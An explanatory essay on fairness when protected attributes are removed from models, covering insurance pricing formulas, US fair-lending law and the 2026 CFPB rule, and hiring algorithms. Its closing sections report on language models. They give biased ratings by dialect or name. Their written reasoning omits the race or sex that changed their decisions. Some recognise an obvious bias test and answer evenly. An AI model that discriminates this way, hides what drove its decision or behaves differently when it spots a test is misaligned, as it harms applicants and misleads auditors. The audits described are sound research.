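These raw averages are not adjusted for what people drive or how far, so they cannot show whether the ban worked. Average prices for men and women would still differ under discrimination-free pricing if men drove larger cars. The gap might have widened because insurers had learned to measure risky driving better, or because they had found better proxies for sex. If the permitted features together were enough to identify every customer's sex, P(d | X) would always be 0 or 1, and the blind prices in the example would equal the aware ones, with the full gap of £260. A researcher would need insurers' records of prices and claims, along with each customer's sex, to distinguish these explanations.

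Some insurers did start measuring driving itself. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* describes Drive Like a Girl, a British company launched in response to the ban. The company insures people of any gender but requires them to have a device in the car that monitors their driving. This comes close to what Kokott wanted, since it replaces sex with the behaviour that sex had been used to predict.

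Advertising gives insurers a less direct way to keep pricing by sex. If one insurer advertises to women until they make up 80% of its customers for both types of car, its blind prices will be £340 and £440. Because the share of women is the same for both types, the car is not a proxy for sex, and the discrimination-free formula gives the same two prices when applied with this insurer's own customer shares. Yet its customers, most of them women, pay £60 less than they would under the corrected prices of the first insurer, whose customers are half men. The formula can stop a proxy from working within one insurer's prices, but it can't prevent price differences between insurers that attract different customers.

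### Objections to the formula

Competition would make it hard for one insurer to adopt the formula alone. In the example, it would charge drivers of small cars £400 although their claims average £340. A rival charging the blind price could win those customers, leaving the first insurer with drivers of large cars, who pay £500 but whose claims average £560. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges this problem, which insurers call adverse selection, and says it needs more study. If every insurer had to use the formula, none could undercut the others by charging the blind price, so the formula probably makes more sense as a regulation than as a voluntary policy.

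Corrected prices may also bring in too little money overall. Lindholm and colleagues give an illustrative health insurance example with 112 claims, in which the blind prices cover all 112 but the discrimination-free prices cover only 110.77. An insurer can fix this by raising every price slightly or by changing the weights. In the example, weighting women at 48.3%, instead of their actual 44.8% share of customers, makes the total correct. The motor example has no shortfall only because being a man adds the same £200 in both types of car.

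An insurer can't use the formula if one of the permitted features is a degree from a girls' college. No man has that degree, so the insurer has no data from which to estimate such men's claims. It can drop the feature or assume that the difference in claims between men and women is the same for graduates of every college, but it can't check that assumption.

The formula also does not correct label bias tied to a permitted feature. In the mixed city described earlier, averaging over race would leave the false difference in crime rates between Northside and Southside unchanged.

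Another objection is that people may want equality between groups, which the formula does not provide. The *Discussion* paper examines an invented case in which the protected attribute carries no information about claims once the permitted features are known. The aware, blind and discrimination-free prices are then identical, so the blind price contains no guess. It nonetheless fails all three of the most popular tests of group fairness:

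- Prices should have the same distribution in every group.
- Among people with the same claims, prices should have the same distribution in every group.
- Among people who pay the same price, claims should have the same distribution in every group.

Lindholm and colleagues treat this as a puzzle about the tests more than a fault in the price. The first test would forbid an insurer to use a genuine risk factor if its customers in different groups happened to differ on it, while a competitor with different customers could keep using it. Failing the third test is less serious than it sounds, because in their example every group has the same average claims at any given price, and only the spread differs. But the first test does check whether one group ends up paying more, which many people care about.

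### Actuarial work of 2025 and 2026

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, treat pricing as a choice between conflicting aims. They divide it into three decisions: which customers to put in the same class, how to average their expected claims, and how much money to move between classes. They also measure how much each protected group's share of customers varies from class to class, and prove that an insurer that keeps this variation below a certain threshold can no longer charge everyone their exact expected claims.

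In the motor example, exact prices require four classes, each containing only men or only women. Merging these into one class for small cars and one for large cars makes the classes more alike, but raises the mean squared error from 0 to 6,400. Putting everyone in a single class at £450 raises the error to 18,500. The discrimination-free prices keep the two classes, but add £60 to the blind price for small cars and subtract £60 from the blind price for large ones.

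An insurer could also move money in the opposite direction. If it charged about £233 for small cars and £667 for large ones, men would pay £580 on average and women £320, which matches what each group costs. But the difference between the two types of car would then be £433, more than four times the difference due to the car itself, and the mean squared error would be about 17,800. To make each group cover its own costs without pricing by sex, the insurer therefore has to rely much more on car size as a proxy. Hansen and colleagues show more generally that meeting a target for groups can push individual premiums further from expected claims, and that the size of this effect depends on how the groups are spread across the classes.

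Other researchers have adapted the 2022 formula or proposed alternatives to it. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) gives a method for handling several protected attributes at once. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with protected data altered for privacy, and describes work by others that separates the causal routes by which an attribute can affect a price. Separating them would let a regulator accept some routes and reject others, but somebody would have to decide which are fair.

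Regulators can also ban a suspected proxy outright. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives the example of Washington State, where regulators have tried to restrict insurers' use of credit scores because of concerns that the scores are proxies for race and income. Such a ban is simple to enforce, but it also removes any information the factor provides about real risk. In the motor example, banning the use of car size would remove both the £120 that comes from sex and the £100 that comes from the car, so everyone would pay £450.

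American regulators can estimate the two parts separately. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test associated with Colorado's insurance regulator that measures how the estimated effect of a factor changes once the analysis includes race. The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to investigate credit scores in car insurance. In the motor example, including sex in the analysis would reduce the estimated effect of a large car from £220 to £100. A simpler test measures only how well the permitted factors predict the protected attribute. It would show that the car reveals a good deal about the driver's sex, but not that this adds £120 to the difference in price.

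## Consumer credit without sex or race

American lenders have had to price risk without using sex for much longer than European insurers have. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rules, Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011.

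A credit model therefore may not use any protected attribute as a variable except age. Official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as it does not count an older applicant's age against them. Except for mortgages, lenders generally can't even ask for an applicant's sex or race.

Until 2026, a lender could not comply with the law just by ignoring sex and race. Regulation B's commentary described an "effects test", the credit version of the disparate-impact doctrine from *Griggs*. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal results in lending. A lender may charge riskier borrowers more, but it may not justify a higher price for one group by arguing that its members are willing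 to pay more.

A dispute over the Apple Card showed that a lender's claim to ignore sex does little to settle whether its model discriminates. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap in his household. The card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, replied that it did not consider sex, which answered only the charge of disparate treatment.

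New York's Department of Financial Services investigated, using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Couples who share their money may expect the same credit limit, but lenders look at each spouse's own credit history, and someone who has mainly used a partner's account may have very little. The department did, however, criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

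### How lenders test a blind model

To compare groups in this way, a lender needs to know which applicants are women and which are Black, and it usually can't ask. Analysts therefore infer sex from first names and estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73%. The analyst can count this person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

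The most common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which applies the four-fifths rule's calculation to approval rates. Coots and colleagues object that a low ratio may only reflect a difference in creditworthiness. Analysts often respond by using a regression to compare applicants with similar finances. But if the model doesn't use race, analysts who adjust for all its inputs will find no effect of race, because applicants with identical inputs always get the same score. If they omit some inputs, which is likely when a lender has thousands, they may find a false effect or miss a real one.

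A lender with a low ratio can defend its model as a good predictor of default, but the defence may fail if another model would have served it as well with a smaller gap. Lenders therefore search for such models, which lawyers call less discriminatory alternatives. A developer might retrain the model without one input at a time, change the training settings, or have the training process penalise unequal results as well as errors. An invented search might produce these candidates:

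| Model | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Ratio | Defaults among approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 5.0% |
| Without address history | 60% | 47% | 0.78 | 5.0% |
| Without address history or education | 58% | 51% | 0.88 | 6.1% |

Dropping address history is an easy choice because more Black applicants get loans and the default rate stays the same. Dropping education as well requires the developer to decide how many extra defaults a narrower gap is worth, which Regulation B never specified. Searches like this can succeed because many models may predict default almost equally well while approving different people. All three models are blind to race, and the developer uses estimates of race only to choose among them. The CFPB later made even that use of race part of its case against the effects test.

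### How deletion can hurt the people it protects

Deleting sex can cost women loans if they repay more often than men with the same file, much as leaving it out of COMPAS scores overstated women's risk in Broward County. Take the lender from earlier, which earns £500 on a repaid loan, loses £4,500 on a default and turns away anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. Among its applicants are 1,000 people with identical files, 700 men and 300 women, of whom 12% of the men and 6% of the women would default. As with blind insurance prices, the model can only predict the average:

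0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 6% = 10.2%

With sex deleted from the data, the lender rejects every applicant. A model that used sex would have approved the 300 women, and each loan would have earned the lender an average of 0.94 × 500 − 0.06 × 4,500 = £200, or £60,000 in total.

A proxy would help the women here. If 240 of them and 60 of the men had part-time jobs, and the model's inputs included this information, its prediction for those 300 people would fall to 7.2% and the lender would approve them. Data on part-time work could lead a model to copy prejudiced loan officers, but it can also help the model identify good borrowers whom the lender would otherwise reject.

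Reid and O'Callaghan demonstrate the effect with a simulated hiring process in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, an article from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They invented applicants, 66% of them men, and specified how much experience each one had and whether the employer had hired them. Women had less experience on average, as they might after years of family leave, but a woman was more likely to have been hired than a man with the same experience.

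A model given both sex and experience was right about 77% of the applicants it had not seen in training, and 27% of those it selected were women. When Reid and O’Callaghan deleted sex and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 74% and the women's share of those selected fell to 17%. (The accuracy figures presumably give equal weight to hired and rejected applicants. The employer had hired only about a fifth of them, so a model that rejected everyone would otherwise have scored about 80%.)

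The first model gave a negative weight to being male, which an auditor might have taken for discrimination against men. The weight corrected for a difference between the sexes, since a given amount of experience indicated greater suitability in a woman than in a man. Without that correction, the model could not distinguish suitable women from less suitable men. The simulation does not show that the first model was fair to women, because it was trained to predict the employer's past decisions, which could have been prejudiced.

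Reid and O'Callaghan say that deletion can also make outcomes fairer, depending on the data. Deletion tends to help a group whose recorded outcomes are worse than those of other people with the same remaining features, and to hurt a group whose recorded outcomes are better. In the loan officers' 100 identical files, women had worse outcomes, so deleting sex raised their scores from 0.4 to 0.55. In the hiring simulation, women had better outcomes, so deleting sex lowered their scores.

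Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and two colleagues examined the effect using a large public dataset from an international fintech lender, a company that relies on software to make its lending decisions. As Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, explains, they trained models under three simulated legal regimes for loans other than mortgages:

- The lender may collect data on sex and use it in its models.
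- The lender may collect data on sex but may not use it as an input to the models that decide on individual loans.
- The lender may neither collect nor use data on sex, which is roughly the American position.

Banning the use of data on sex led to significantly more discrimination by sex and slightly lower profits. Under every regime, machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models, predicted better and were more profitable. Ovchinnikov attributes this to steps in the training process, such as choosing settings and constructing new features from the raw data, and argues that the law should let lenders collect and use data on sex responsibly.

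Data on sex can be useful even if the model never receives it. Kelley and colleagues found that a lender could reduce discrimination by balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data, or by considering sex when choosing the training settings, though the effects on accuracy and profit varied. But their study covered only sex, and the argument for using a protected attribute is harder to accept when the attribute is race.

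### An audit of 80,000 personal loans

Coots and colleagues studied an American fintech platform that approves and prices loans automatically, without using sex or race. The platform gave them data on 79,251 three-year personal loans it made in 2019, including all the risk variables it used and each borrower's monthly repayments. It had estimated its borrowers' race and sex from their names and addresses.

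The audit used a test of profits that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. If a lender prices loans accurately and competition limits its margins, loans to every group should be about equally profitable, because riskier borrowers pay enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults. A higher profit on one group suggests that the lender is overcharging that group for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly rate of interest the lender earns after accounting for missed payments. A lender that pays out $1,000 and gets back $1,083 a year later has a return of 8.3%.

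Default rates would have been a worse guide than profits. Suppose a lender estimates every risk perfectly and lends to anyone below 10%. If half of one group's borrowers have a 2% risk and the other half have an 8% risk, 5% of the group will default. If nine in ten of another group's borrowers have the 8% risk and the rest have the 2% risk, 7.4% of that group will default, although the lender held everyone to the same standard. Comparing profits avoids this problem because riskier borrowers pay higher interest rates.

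The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women, and loans to women were also more profitable within each racial group. By Becker's test, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk, compared with other borrowers.

Coots and colleagues also found that lower risk did not explain why the platform earned less from Black borrowers and men. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and these groups were among the riskiest, so it had set some of its highest profit targets for them. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. This suggests that the gaps did not arise because Black borrowers and men were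 better at turning down expensive offers.

Miscalibration accounts for at least part of the gaps. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind model on the same inputs. The model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would, while its predictions for men and for the other racial groups were about right. The platform's own score probably made the same errors, since among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

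The researchers then used the estimates of each borrower's race and sex to train an aware model. Its predictions matched the actual default rates in every group. The table shows the platform's returns and the changes that Coots and colleagues expect from using the aware model instead of the blind one.

| Group | Return on actual loans | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
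| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | +1 point | Little change |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer the aware model. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the blind model rated the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time and the aware model 66.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An error that changes the price for a whole group can have almost no effect on a measure averaged over everyone.

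Excluding sex and race from the model thus hurt women and helped Black borrowers, both groups that ECOA protects. Women repaid better than men with similar files, so they would gain if the model included sex. Black borrowers repaid less often than others with similar files, so including race would hurt them.

Using race to improve accuracy is also harder to defend here than using sex was for women's COMPAS scores. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends during a bad month, which a credit file does not record. If that explains the gap, a lender that used race to improve its predictions would charge Black borrowers more for having less of this help. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the Act, even if every prediction is correct.

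Current law gives the platform no easy way to correct its prices. Coots and colleagues argue that price gaps unrelated to risk could amount to disparate impact, but that using race or sex to remove them would be disparate treatment. The platform could look for a neutral input that corrects the predictions, but it is unclear what that would be. The two ways of testing a model can also give conflicting results. A lender that approves few Black applicants has a reason to look for a model that approves more of them, while its profits may suggest that it already lends to Black borrowers on favourable terms.

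The profit test would not detect discrimination by a lender that rejected Black applicants at random but charged fair prices to those it accepted. Errors in the estimates of race may also hide part of the gaps. The audit covers only one lender, but its results fit research that Coots and colleagues cite on consumer credit scores. Those scores underestimate the risk of default for Black borrowers and, among people with poor credit, overestimate it for women.

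The blind and aware models made different predictions, so the platform's other inputs did not fully reveal race and sex, though inputs can reveal a lot without revealing everything. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis simulated a lender's pricing with data from real mortgage applications. The other inputs could be enough to predict an applicant's race, and deleting race did little to close the gap in predicted risk between white and minority applicants. Deleting the inputs most closely correlated with race did not solve the problem either, because the remaining inputs still contained much of the same information. Gillis concludes that regulators should worry less about which inputs a lender uses and test the prices its model would give to different groups.

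### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The CFPB moved in the opposite direction with a rule published on 22 April 2026, which removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for one. Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy for a protected attribute, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that attribute.

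This would cover a lender that chose zip codes to keep out Black borrowers. It probably would not cover the more common case, in which a developer gave a model zip codes along with hundreds of other inputs and let the training process set their weights. If a lender discovered the discriminatory effect and kept the model anyway, a borrower could argue that the lender intended it, but American courts have usually required more than knowledge to prove intent.

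The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. ECOA allows these programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and lenders could previously use them to consider such attributes lawfully.

The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it treated language about the effects of an action as central. That law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status. ECOA only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected attribute. The Federal Reserve Board had based the effects test on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that cited *Griggs*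 as a guide. The CFPB considers those reports insufficient without support in the Act's text.

It also argues that the effects test pushes lenders towards using race. A lender that fears liability for unequal results has to study its results by race and may change its policies because of them. The CFPB says this could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On this reasoning, a search for less discriminatory alternatives is suspect. The objection seems weaker for a search among blind models, since any model the lender picks still gives two applicants with the same file the same answer. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

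Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, so borrowers need a claim that does not require such proof. The CFPB replied that a lender's neutral policy can still be unlawful if it is a pretext for discrimination, and that liability for effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit.

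Opponents also disputed the CFPB's reading of the Act. They noted that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed ECOA. The CFPB answered that the Court had used "because of" in the same way. Opponents also pointed out that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far a violation was intentional, and argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thought the provision could refer to degrees of intent.

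The opponents' comparison with another part of the Fair Housing Act seems stronger. Section 805(a), which covers home loans, has no language about effects and is worded much like ECOA, yet the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The CFPB responded that the same section exempts property appraisers in a way that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no such exemption.

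Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes the first, which the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. NFHA says the rule reverses 50 years of fair lending protections. Its co-plaintiffs are the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS provides statistical analysis to lenders, and SolasAI sells software that helps them detect and reduce bias in machine-learning models, so both have a commercial interest in the effects test.

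The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that a 32-day comment period over Thanksgiving was too short, and that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, has no lawful authority to run the agency. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the rule has taken effect. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Judge Beryl Howell has set a briefing schedule that runs into January 2027.

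According to the blog, the lower courts are likely to uphold disparate-impact claims under ECOA if they reach the question, but the Supreme Court may well reject them. The blog also suggests that the administration wanted a lawsuit that would bring the issue before that Court. If the plaintiffs win only on procedural grounds, the rule will go back to the CFPB and the question will remain open.

The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs also challenge the limits on special purpose programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. They say the old ban had stopped lenders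 from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA and ask a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and an appeals court accepted a disparate-impact claim under ECOA in 1982. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a borrower could win the legal argument and still recover nothing.

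Other laws still apply to some neutral lending rules. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state increase its own enforcement, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). One commenter on the CFPB's rule predicted that banks would change their compliance programmes very little, because states and private parties could still sue them.

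Borrowers have less protection on credit cards, car loans and most personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover this credit. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. In a state with no disparate-impact law of its own, a woman overcharged for a personal loan by a model that does not use sex as an input would probably have to prove that someone at the lender intended the model to overcharge her.

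## Hiring software from Amazon's experiment to Workday

In 2014 Amazon set up a team of engineers in Edinburgh to automate part of its search for recruits. The team built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars, but the company abandoned the project within about three years. Almost all public knowledge of it comes from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relies on five anonymous sources.

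The engineers trained the programs on résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years. They built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from those résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing code. They favoured people who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured". By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name.

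Amazon edited the programs so that these terms no longer counted. According to Dastin's sources, nobody could guarantee that the models would not find other ways of sorting candidates that were just as discriminatory. Suppose that men use each of five verbs twice as often as women do and that, among people of the same sex, using one verb doesn't change the chance of using another. If half of all applicants are women, a résumé with one of the verbs has a two-in-three chance of coming from a man. A résumé with all five is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman, which makes the chance 97%. Engineers who check words one at a time could easily miss all five verbs, because each reveals little by itself.

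Besides discriminating by sex, the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 after its executives lost hope for the project.

The Amazon case is famous but less thoroughly documented than St George's, where a public body investigated and published its findings. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The usual explanation, that the program learned from sexist hiring, is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it because Dastin does not report what label the models learned to predict. If the label was "hired", the models may have reproduced recruiters' preferences, as Franglen's program did. If the models scored applicants by their resemblance to past applicants, they could have scored women lower because few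 women had applied, even if the records contained no prejudiced decisions.

### Models that read the whole résumé

Amazon's engineers could edit a list of terms, but employers increasingly use large language models, which process a résumé as continuous text. Developers train these models to predict missing or upcoming words in a vast collection of writing, much of it from the web, and then usually adjust the models' answers using feedback from people. An employer can ask the finished model whether to interview someone without giving it any records of past hiring. The employer has no column for race or sex to delete, and the model may have learned prejudice from its training text that is unrelated to the employer's own decisions.

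*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also compared unmatched tweets in the two dialects and found similar results overall.

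They tested 12 versions of five models, the most recent being GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans psychologists had recorded since 1933. When the researchers asked the same models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. Training with human feedback improved those direct answers but made no clear difference to the associations with dialect.

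Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match speakers with occupations. The models linked speakers of African American English less strongly with jobs in general, and linked them with less prestigious jobs. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with the dialect, and cook, soldier and guard were among the most. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. No real court decides a case this way, and no employer should hire from a single tweet, so these figures show a tendency of the models, not a rate of discrimination. Neither a general bias against noisy text nor one against other dialects, such as Appalachian English, adequately explained the results.

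The tendency has persisted in later models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put yes-or-no questions about short texts to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the texts were biographies that differed only in the person's name. All 19 models judged people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. In the other experiment, the texts were self-introductions with the same content in two dialects. All 19 models judged the writer less hireable when the introduction was in African American English, by an average of 30 points.

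Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily detect by swapping the name on a résumé, but not the less visible bias. That fits the results, though the study did not examine how developers trained the models. The dialect figures for hiring also come from only 15 pairs of texts, which applied the features of the dialect systematically, and few people write résumés that way. The problem seems more likely to affect employers that use a model to assess interview transcripts or social media posts. Under disparate impact law, an employer that defended this practice by saying the job requires standard English would have to show that it does.

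Comparing candidates directly may increase dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate pairs of tweets from the same collection for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects was larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated each alone. The researchers then retrained a small model to give both versions the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not consistently reduce it when the model compared them.

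### Realistic prompts and hidden names

An employer worried about bias might tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this worked, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that it can fail when the request is more like real hiring. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or white, or a man or a woman. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

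With a plain request, the models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates rose to between 6 and 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to 11 points in a smaller model from Mistral. Wherever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

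Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and neither was ever mentioned in its written reasoning. An employer that kept this reasoning as evidence of fair treatment would have neutral explanations on file for biased decisions.

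Hiding names did not solve the problem either. The researchers added membership of a college's "Alumni Tech Network" to résumés without names. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. A college can also suggest other things, such as prestige, but a further experiment suggests that race played a part.

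In that experiment, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal workings. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its many layers. The researchers ran the model on short invented texts about white and Black people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. After some rescaling, this gave a direction, u, along which activations vary with race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. When the model later read a résumé, they adjusted every activation v as follows:

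v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 on this measure and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. The adjustment sets the measure to 2 for every activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

This is the closest equivalent in a language model to deleting a column of data. The adjustment reduced the gap to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the gap between the colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using unrelated texts that never mentioned them. The adjusted models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test.

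An employer can use this method only with access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks tested it on four openly available models, not the commercial ones. Finding the directions also requires texts that signal race or sex, much as an insurer needs data on sex to calculate a price that does not depend on it. The study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and most requests did not include a detailed job description, so the method could perform differently in a real recruitment system.

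### Tests of newer models

Audits from 2026 mostly find that newer models treat names more evenly than older ones, or favour women and minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, and the models answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model favoured white candidates or men.

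| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap slightly exceeded the 1.6 points that researchers found when they sent similar applications to 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and the largest gap in favour of Black candidates was 3 points. Gao and colleagues think developers first overcorrected for prejudice in the training text and have since moved closer to neutrality, but they did not test this explanation and studied only one model from 2023.

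Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job and loan applications and on patients awaiting emergency care. They compared white names with Black, Hispanic and Asian names, and men's names with women's. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of candidates, and the gap between white and Black names was 0.2 points.

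Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can detect an obvious test. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked what the request was for, the models usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore relied on a disguised test, in which the applications also differed in quality and each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, at least as much as any measured effect of race. The results are good evidence against a large penalty for names in these models, but the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could have missed small effects.

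A fair decision about whom to interview does not guarantee fair pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. The men's versions received estimates between 1% and 2.8% higher on average. Besides different names, titles and pronouns, the women's versions had words such as "understanding" and the men's had words such as "technical", because people often describe women and men that way. When both versions had the same descriptions, the names, titles and pronouns alone still raised men's estimates in some of the models. If an employer removed all three, the descriptions could still cause much of the gap.

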